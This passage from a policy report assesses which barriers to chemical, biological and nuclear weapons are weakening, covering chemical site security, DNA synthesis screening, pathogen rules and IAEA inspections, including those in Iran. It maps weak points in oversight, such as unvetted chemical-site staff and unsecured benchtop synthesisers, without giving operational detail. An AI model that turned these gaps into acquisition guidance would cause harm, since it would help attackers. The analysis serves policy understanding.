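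CISA's authority to enforce the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) lapsed on 28 July 2023. According to CISA's notice, reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023), about 3,300 high-risk sites were no longer bound by the rules. Later official documents put the number at about 3,200. Owners may keep their fences, cameras and guards, but CISA can no longer inspect the sites or require them to follow their security plans, as its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* confirms.

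More than three years later, Congress has not restored the rules. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes this largely to one senator. The replacement is a voluntary CISA program called ChemLock, which offers advice and training. The administration's 2026 budget proposed eliminating it, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). The program survived but lost most of its site visits. *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

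It is uncertain how much easier this makes it to obtain a weapon. The strongest case for alarm comes from CISA, which said in HS Today's *CFATS Expiration* that it had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. Such gaps now go unnoticed unless the owner looks for them. But a security gap does not always lead to a theft, and CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed how ending the programme had affected security. The old inspection data are no longer in a form that auditors can use.

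Site owners and officials told GAO that the greatest loss was staff vetting. Under the programme, CISA checked people with access to dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot consult. It vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. According to HS Today's article, about 41,000 people gained access without vetting in the first few months after the lapse. At the programme's earlier rate, roughly one of them would have been on the watchlist.

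Being on a watchlist does not prove that someone is planning an attack. But the figure of one person leaves out anyone who didn't apply for a job because of the check. Ordinary purchase controls also miss trained employees with lawful access. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year, which seems modest for covering that gap. GAO recommended a voluntary version in September 2026, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected the idea, arguing that it no longer had the legal framework under which the old checks operated.

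The programme also covered attacks on the sites themselves. An attacker who releases a chemical where it is stored does not need to make, move or weaponise it. The department estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of an American site with high-risk chemicals. Site security is the main barrier to this kind of attack, so the programme's lapse matters more here than for a group trying to make a nerve agent.

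### Syria, Ukraine and a weaker norm

Fear of how other governments will react restrains states more than terrorists. Blum thinks the norm against chemical weapons is eroding. Syria repeatedly used sarin and chlorine during its civil war. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after the sarin attack on Ghouta, and the government that ordered the attacks stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

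In Ukraine, the accusations concern less lethal chemicals. In January 2025, Blum described Russia's use of tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, as "alleged". In August 2026, Arnold and Mauroni treated the use of chloropicrin as fact and said it was continuing. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The treaty lets police use tear gas against rioters but bans it as a method of warfare, so Russia would be in breach even if it had used only tear gas in combat.

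Blum attributes the choice of chemicals to the fact that the treaty's members have to enforce it themselves. A government that expects a weak response may risk using an irritant, or a small attack it can deny, while still avoiding anything that would force others to act. He thinks chemical warfare with hundreds or thousands of tonnes is probably over unless the norm collapses completely. The erosion is therefore limited, and it affects what governments dare to do more than what they can do.

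State chemical weapons programmes can make it easier for others to acquire these weapons. Every active programme trains people and creates stocks, and both may outlast the government that paid for them, as inspectors are finding in Syria. Fewer American specialists are now watching for this. Arnold and Mauroni list several offices that the Trump administration has moved to shrink or close, including the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction.

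### Material, equipment and skill

Whether materials are becoming easier to get depends on the chemical. The ingredients of the classic warfare agents are harder to get than when Aum bought them, because sellers and governments now watch for unusual orders. The declared stockpiles are also gone. Toxic industrial chemicals have always been easy to find, and in the United States they have probably become somewhat easier to steal since 2023, although nobody has measured by how much. The material barrier is therefore low for a crude attack but higher than in 1995 for a nerve agent.

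Equipment is probably getting easier to obtain, but slowly. Most of it is ordinary industrial machinry, and more countries now make it. Export controls slow down a foreign government that needs a whole plant, but they matter less to a small group that can buy what it needs at home. Equipment was not what stopped Aum or the Islamic State, so cheaper machines alone would not have changed much for either.

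Experts disagree most about the skill barrier. In 2024 OpenAI said it focused its weapons testing on biology because biology had the lowest barriers to entry of any area of catastrophic risk. Blum calls this claim "highly debateable and probably wrong", since chemical weapons are relatively easy to produce and attackers have used them far more often than biological ones. Part of the dispute may be about scale. Making a toxic chemical and hurting a few people with it takes moderate skill, but killing thousands takes much more, and no non-state group has managed it. Blum himself notes that states stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the Cold War, which suggests that a good chemical weapon is about as hard to design as a good drug.

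There is little evidence that this higher level of skill has become more common. More people study chemistry than in 1995, and far more information is online. Yet the Islamic State, twenty years after Aum and with much greater resources, made a poor version of a much older agent. Two groups are too few to establish a trend, and both were active before chatbots could answer a chemist's questions. Better data may be slow to arrive, because in 2024 the American government stopped funding the University of Maryland's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases involving violent non-state actors. Arnold and Mauroni report that the researchers still collect cases but can no longer afford to maintain the database.

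## Which barriers to biological weapons are falling?

Materials and equipment for laboratory biology have become much cheaper and easier to buy, mostly because of demand from medicine and industry. Experts disagree about whether the skill barrier has also fallen. One of the richest groups ever to try a biological attack lacked the necessary skill. Some controls are getting tighter. In November 2026, the United States announced stricter rules for buying synthetic DNA, but they cover only federally funded researchers and will not apply in full until October 2027.

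### What past attackers managed

Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin. In 1993 its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo and harmed nobody. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on laboratory skill, Olvera blames the failure on a lack of experience. The cult had material, equipment, money and specialists, including microbiologists, but the specialists had not done the particular tasks involved.

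One reader of the essay, who claimed to have worked with DNA, replied that Aum was freakishly incompetent and that other groups might do better. The reader cited a 1984 attack in Oregon in which members of a religious commune contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. The commune had its own medical laboratory, and it did not need a deadly organism because its aim was to keep voters at home during a local election. The case suggests that the barriers to spreading a common illness are fairly low, but it offers little evidence about the barriers to a weapon that could kill large numbers of people.

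The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, five of whom died. About 32,000 others took preventive antibiotics, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the letters, his job had already given him the material, equipment and skill he needed, and he could use the mail for delivery. The main remaining barrier was the chance that his employer would notice. Ivins died in 2008 before he could stand trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

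Most plots involving the plant toxin ricin have failed. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), describes three jihadist cases, in Britain in 2003, Cologne in 2018 and the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025. None of the plotters used a weapon. Ricin comes from a common plant, so material was not the obstacle, and Bergen concludes that ricin weapons in terrorists' hands were almost always duds. But police made arrests in all three cases before anyone could find out how well the weapon worked, so the plots are at least as good evidence of the risk of detection as of a lack of skill.

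These few cases suggest that a lack of skill stops outsiders, while supervision may be almost the only barrier for an insider. All of the cases either predate the latest AI systems or made no known use of them, and most also predate cheap synthetic DNA.

### Cheaper DNA

Sequencing DNA (reading it) and synthesizing it (making it to order) have both become far cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $525 in May 2022. The price of synthesis has fallen less. Suppliers' advertised prices for making a gene fell from very roughly $10 per base, or letter of the genetic code, in 2000 to less than 10 cents by the late 2010s.

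Cheap DNA synthesis matters more here than cheap sequencing, which mainly gives people information. Synthesis lets a customer obtain a stretch of DNA without first having the organism it comes from. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls synthesis a critical control point, the step at which a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

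A lower price removes a barrier only for people who could not afford the old one. Aum could have paid the prices of 2000 many times over. A student or a small cell might not have been able to, so the fall in price has probably increased the number of people who could make an attempt, without helping the richest of them much. DNA is also not a living organism, let alone a weapon, and Olvera points out that turning it into one takes further work that no legitimate automated laboratory would do for a customer.

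### Laboratories for hire and machines for the bench

Biologists no longer need to own every machine they use. Contract research organisations run experiments for drug companies and universities, and some newer laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet to robots that do the work. These services have spread because they let small companies test ideas without paying for a building and staff.

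Early in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. According to the Hindustan Times, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The experiment shows how much routine testing a customer can now hand over, at least if it is a large company working closely with the laboratory's owner.

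Hiring a laboratory lowers the equipment barrier for an actor with bad intentions, but it exposes the work to the company's staff, who can ask what it is for and who keep records. How much this deters anyone depends on whether the company checks its customers, and Olvera notes that rules for automated laboratories are not yet in place. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on biological security, has started a programme on the problem, which will begin with contract and automated laboratories and with physical materials such as live pathogens (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

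Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so researchers get it sooner and can keep unpublished work private. Because the owner no longer has to send each order to an outside company that would see it, any check has to be built into the machine. Monrad and colleagues think securing these machines is necessary, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

### Can laboratory skill spread?

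The case that skill remains scarce rests partly on history. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon from the institute that designed it to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed protocols and samples but still took five years to make the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments, and the result differed from the original.

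If those professionals, with a government behind them, could not work from written instructions, a novice alone in a garage would presumably do much worse. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times themselves. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately takes practice. Small mistakes also matter more with living material than with most chemicals, because a stray microbe can multiply and ruin a culture before a beginner notices.

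But much of this skill has become easier to acquire. Companies sell kits that replace a delicate procedure with a few standard steps. Universities train more people, and community laboratories teach amateurs. The student competition iGEM, in which teams engineer harmless microbes, grew from five teams in 2004 to about 400 a year two decades later. Automation goes further by letting experts build their judgement into machines that others can use. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system, BioMARS, that grew cells about as well as people did by hand.

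The reader who defended would-be attackers' competence also thought Olvera had exaggerated the difficulty of ordinary bench work, and wrote that most of it needs steady hands and first-year university knowledge. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge. Olvera accepts part of the point. Pharmaceutical companies already run automated systems that capture some expert judgement, although specialists have to set them up again for each new task. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots eventually.

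Each side's best evidence comes from work unlike what a small group would have to do. Staff at the Soviet plant were trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which is harder than making a small amount. Students in a competition work with safe organisms and well-tested parts, and a supervisor helps when something fails. A secret group's project would be smaller than the Soviet one but harder than the students', and the group would have nobody to ask for help. The number of people who can do basic laboratory work has almost certainly grown, but the number who could make a weapon may not have grown as fast.

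In a controlled trial with 153 novices, access to AI models did not significantly improve their success at laboratory tasks. A later analysis, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

Terrorist groups recruit educated people. Bergen and a colleague looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005 and found that more than half had attended university, and that more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. An engineer may learn laboratory work faster than someone without a degree, but would still have to learn it. The sample is also old and covers only attacks that went ahead, none of them biological.

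### What synthesis screening checks

Companies that screen DNA orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is and whether the customer has a plausible reason to want the DNA. They then fill the order, hold it for more questions or refuse it. Screening raises the material barrier and creates a record that investigators can use later.

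In most of the world, companies decide for themselves whether to screen orders. Many of the large ones do so voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, but others do not. A company that screens pays for software and staff, and may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't. The large American suppliers have therefore backed a law that would apply to every company in the market.

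Screening works best against people who need the DNA and have no other way to get it. It would not have stopped the ricin plotters, or Ivins if he sent the letters. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls it only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Researchers have also found technical gaps in screening, and Monrad and colleagues accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped.

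### American policy since 2010

The US government first published guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as voluntary best practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how industry turned that guidance into its own standards, which it updated in 2017, and how the government revised the guidance in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, then made screening a condition of federal research funding.

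The detailed rules followed on 29 April 2024, in a framework from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. The government used its position as the main funder of the suppliers' customers instead of regulating the suppliers directly.

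Most funded researchers were due to start complying with the nucleic acid synthesis screening framework on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. But President Trump had rescinded Biden's order in January, and on 5 May he signed a new one on biological research safety that told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by well over a year. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the White House that more than 400 days had passed and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed.

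Pressure also came from outside government. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also supported it, according to ChinaTalk. The burden of screening falls on DNA suppliers, so AI companies give up very little by supporting it.

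On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes its requirements. Federally funded life scientists must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

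The policy is stricter than the 2024 framework. A new benchtop synthesiser must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will test screening systems and suppliers, whereas suppliers previously mostly vouched for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will probably respond by policing their own laboratories' purchases.

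Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of the policy, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The NTI article raises the same problem, since the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The rules do not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled lone attacker to get synthetic DNA. Suppliers with many federally funded customers may well do this, but those that sell only to private buyers have less reason to.

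### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

Only Congress can extend the duty to screen DNA orders to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a site at NIST to test security tools and order a review of federal powers in this area, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that suppliers would face audits and adversarial tests, in which someone poses as a dangerous customer.

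A House bill on the security of DNA synthesis followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress. It wants a single law covering every supplier, with binding rules within a year and a review every two years.

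The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require companies selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the EU to carry out screening. This would go further than the American policy because it would apply regardless of who funds the customer. Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary, but the government has been considering whether to make it compulsory. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also lists New Zealand as having a parallel effort.

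Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American standards. This seems plausible for companies that export a lot, but less so for those that sell mostly at home. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, and argues that talks between Washington and Beijing should cover screening.

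### Who may keep dangerous pathogens

Rules on live pathogens are older and stricter than rules on DNA. In 1995 an American with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail, and prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of the most dangerous organisms and toxins, known in American law as select agents. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended the rules to cover possession. Laboratories that keep select agents must now register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks the people who have access.

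A 2001 law requires British laboratories to tell the Home Office if they hold listed pathogens, and allows the police to require better security. The Australia Group, which coordinates export licences for chemicals, keeps similar lists for pathogens and biological equipment. These controls make it much harder to buy pathogens openly than in 1995, although no register can cover organisms that also occur in nature.

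Enforcement is patchy. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, American border officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and authorities have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident. The Defense Department itself sent out live anthrax for years in shipments that were supposed to be harmless.

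The United States has also restricted what scientists may do with pathogens they hold lawfully. A policy of 28 July 2026 covers research that could make organisms more dangerous, along with certain work abroad. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that officials will now consider an experiment's likely consequences, whereas earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy's ban on seven categories of experiment, which he reads as covering the revival of the 1918 influenza virus. The policy affects terrorists only indirectly, since they do not apply for research grants, but it may prevent some hazardous strains and methods from being developed.

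States face less outside scrutiny of biological weapons than of chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants members to add on-site inspections. She argues that inspections would help even if they caught nobody, because the threat of a visit has led past programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy documents, and such interruptions easily harm living agents.

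### Which trends have figures behind them

The sequencing data are the best because a government institute collected them with the same method for two decades. The synthesis figures are rougher because they come from price lists, and large customers negotiate discounts. Both series describe what a lawful customer pays. They leave out what a covert group would spend on secrecy and failed experiments, which could easily exceed its bill for DNA.

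There is good evidence that laboratories for hire and benchtop machines are spreading, but public counts are scarce, and a count would not show how many suppliers would serve a suspicious customer. The claims about skill are the least settled. Researchers could test them by having new groups of beginners attempt the same laboratory tasks every few years, using whatever kits and machines were then on sale. Until then, the claims that biology is getting easier and that tacit knowledge still protects us are both largely judgements from experience.

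The dates and legal texts of the controls are certain, but their effects are mostly unknown. Monrad and colleagues have set targets for 2030 that would make progress easier to check. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. NIST's planned tests could provide some of the missing data if Congress funds them.

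## Do scarce material and inspections still block the nuclear route?

The scarcity of nuclear material still stops terrorists and criminals from building a nuclear weapon. As far as anyone knows, no group outside government has obtained enough for one, and fewer countries now hold any weapons-usable material than in the 1990s. Scarcity is a weaker barrier to governments, which can make the material themselves, given enough time and money. International inspectors are supposed to notice if they do, but inspectors have been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025.

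### Why material is the binding constraint

The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a bomb from published sources. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. They lacked fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires.

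Uranium-235, the isotope needed for reactor fuel and weapons, makes up less than one per cent of the uranium in mined ore, as Winkie (2026) explains in *Iran's nuclear stockpile*. Enrichment raises that share to as much as 5 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium. Uranium counts as "highly enriched" from 20 per cent. Enrichment gets easier as the share rises, and going from 60 to 90 per cent takes less effort than going from natural uranium to 5, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-Iran's strongest card in nuclear talks*. A government with a stock of 60 per cent uranium has therefore already done most of the work needed to reach weapons-grade.

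Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a government has to extract it from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Both kinds of facility are large and easy to see. Enrichment plants can be much smaller, although industrial-scale ones are also hard to hide. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, used satellite images to follow a new plant at Lanzhou from the start of work around October 2024 to its apparent completion in February 2026. A government that wanted secrecy would build something smaller, probably underground. Two of the three enrichment sites Iran was known to be running in June 2025 were underground.

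Governments also need equipment and skill. Libya bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's black-market network, but it had made little progress with them when it gave up its programme in 2003.

A terrorist group could not realistically build such plants, so it would have to steal fissile material, buy it or receive it from a government. Large amounts exist, but the material is hard to get because governments guard it and nobody sells it openly. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. All but about 51 tonnes belonged to countries with nuclear weapons.

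### How inspectors check

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. Those members must also accept nuclear safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

A government first declares what material it has and where, and describes the layout of each facility so that inspectors know how material could leave. Operators then keep accounts of all material that enters, leaves or changes form. Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with what they count and measure, and they leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Once a year, the IAEA states whether it has found any sign that declared material has gone missing.

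These checks once covered almost nothing beyond what governments chose to declare. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that join must report on much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge manufacturing, and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it for two periods without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

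Inspectors are good at noticing when a sizeable amount of nuclear material is missing from a declared store. They are less certain at plants that process material in bulk, where small measurement errors add up over a year. Finding an undeclared plant is harder still, and usually depends on a tip, a satellite image or an unusual purchase abroad.

Detecting a violation doesn't always stop it, because the IAEA can only report it to its board and to the UN Security Council. In 1992 inspectors took samples in North Korea that contradicted the government's account of its plutonium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

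The IAEA also does not guard nuclear material, and it monitors only a small part of the world's stock. According to IPFM, about 8 of the 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are under international safeguards, as are 165 of the 570 tonnes of plutonium if other international monitoring is counted. Most of the rest is in nuclear-armed states, which have no duty to open it to inspectors. Safeguards are therefore mainly a barrier to more states getting nuclear weapons. Preventing theft depends on each country's own guards, fences and staff checks.

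### Fewer places to steal from

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium to research reactors in dozens of countries, many of them at universities and institutes with far lighter security than a weapons site. The United States has spent decades taking the material back. NNSA (2026), the federal agency in charge of the American nuclear arsenal, says it has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1996. It also helps reactors switch to less enriched fuel or shut down, so that they no longer need highly enriched uranium, according to the Energy Department's budget request (DOE, 2025).

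That total is only about 0.4 per cent of the current world stock, but it probably accounted for a much larger share of the theft risk because it came from some of the least protected sites.

Some removals matter less than others. In May 2026 NNSA announced that it had taken 13.5 kilograms of uranium from a Venezuelan research reactor that had stopped working in 1991, and said this reduced the risk to the American homeland. IPFM's *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) adds that the uranium was enriched to "just above 20%" and was still in spent fuel. It was therefore a long way from weapons-grade.

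The number of countries with weapons-usable material is a better measure of the trend. NTI, the security non-profit, once counted 25, which it said was half the number in 1992. Its index, which counts countries with at least a kilogram, listed 32 in 2012 and 22 in 2020 (NTI 2021). NTI (2023) still listed 22. The decline may have stopped because the countries that could most easily give up their material have done so. Most of the remaining holders have nuclear weapons or a large nuclear industry and are unlikely to give up their material.

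The law on guarding nuclear material has become stricter. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mostly with international shipments. An amendment in force since 2016 also requires members to protect material in use and storage at home, and to make sabotage of a nuclear facility a crime. More than 130 states have joined the amendment, but the convention has no inspectors to check whether they comply.

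Since then, progress has slowed and in places reversed. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median security score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall since the index began. *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (Roecker, 2025) attributes the lower scores to growing plutonium stocks, less openness between governments and more political violence. The change is small, and because the index is based partly on laws and published policies, it is only indirect evidence of how well a storage site would withstand thieves.

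Disposal of surplus weapons material has more clearly stalled. According to IPFM, the United States ended its main plutonium disposal programme in May 2025 and offered the material to industry instead. In October 2025 Russia formally left the agreement requiring both countries to dispose of surplus plutonium. If American companies take up the offer, more people will handle plutonium and more of it will travel by road, which gives thieves opportunities they do not have while it is in a military store.

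### What the trafficking data show

The IAEA has collected reports of lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material since 1993. By the end of 2025, its Incident and Trafficking Database listed 4,626 incidents. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA considered 359 of them definitely or probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, could not tell whether another 1,120 were, and considered the rest unconnected.

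Only about 14 per cent of the incidents the IAEA tracks involve nuclear material, and their number has been falling for years, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Very few have involved anything close to what a bomb-maker needs. Between 1993 and 2019, the incidents connected with trafficking or malicious use included 12 with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium, according to IAEA data in Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. In 2024 the IAEA described most trafficking as "amateur" or opportunistic and said that no well-organised case had occurred for almost a decade (BusinessLIVE, *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows*, 2024).

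States reported 236 incidents to the IAEA in 2025, up from 147 in 2024. The number rose because states reported older cases late, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). IAEA (2025) considered only three of the 147 incidents in 2024 likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

These figures are incomplete. Reporting is voluntary, only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, and the database misses smugglers who are never caught. The fall in nuclear cases could mean that less material is in circulation or that sellers have become more careful. The first explanation is more likely because governments have removed material from many poorly guarded sites, but the database alone cannot confirm it.

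Most of the stolen items are radioactive sources from industry and medicine. They are useless for a nuclear weapon but could go into a radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. This material is much easier to get, because hospitals and factories everywhere use such sources. More than half of all recorded thefts happened during transport, and thieves often want only the scrap metal. The likely harm from a dirty bomb is also much lower, mostly contamination, fear and a long clean-up. No terrorist is known to have killed anyone with one, but an accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987 killed four people. Scavengers had opened an abandoned medical device without knowing what it was, and the authorities had to check more than 100,000 other people for contamination.

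### Iran after the strikes

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. They knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It had another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Israel attacked on 13 June, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites.

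By November 2025 the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of counts, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors treat today's stock as the one they measured before. Once the record has a gap, they have to find and measure everything again.

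The situation has since worsened. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites before the fighting eased in April. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but have seen no other site recently.

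In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, believes that a little over 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent is in tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody has been able to check.

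The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attack began. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged much of Iran's enrichment equipment, and Grossi said in 2025 that they had delayed its ability to make a weapon "considerably". But they also ended the inspections most likely to detect an attempt. Eric Brewer of NTI told Winkie that Iran could enrich its stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium to weapons-grade within days or weeks if it had a working plant. Iran would then still have to turn the uranium into a weapon. Foreign intelligence agencies are watching, but the American government's offer of $20 million for information suggests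 that there are gaps in what they know.

Iran denies wanting a bomb and refuses to readmit inspectors while the United States threatens more attacks. Its mission to the IAEA said normal safeguards "cannot and will not resume under abnormal circumstances" (Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*). Iran also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Other governments may conclude that declaring a site helps an enemy target it. They could equally conclude that Iran invited the attack by enriching uranium far beyond any ordinary civilian need. The effect on their behaviour is therefore hard to predict.

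### A third treaty conference without agreement

The members of the NPT review it every five years or so. Their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as had the previous two. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that delegates cut a long passage on Iran to one bracketed paragraph, which said the country "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", but still could not agree on it. The United States blamed Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

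The failure does not change anyone's legal duties, and inspections elsewhere continue as before. But the conference's president called it "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections partly because the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. If they stop believing that promise, it will be harder to persuade them to accept stricter checks, such as a compulsory Additional Protocol.

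### Reactor fuel just under 20 per cent

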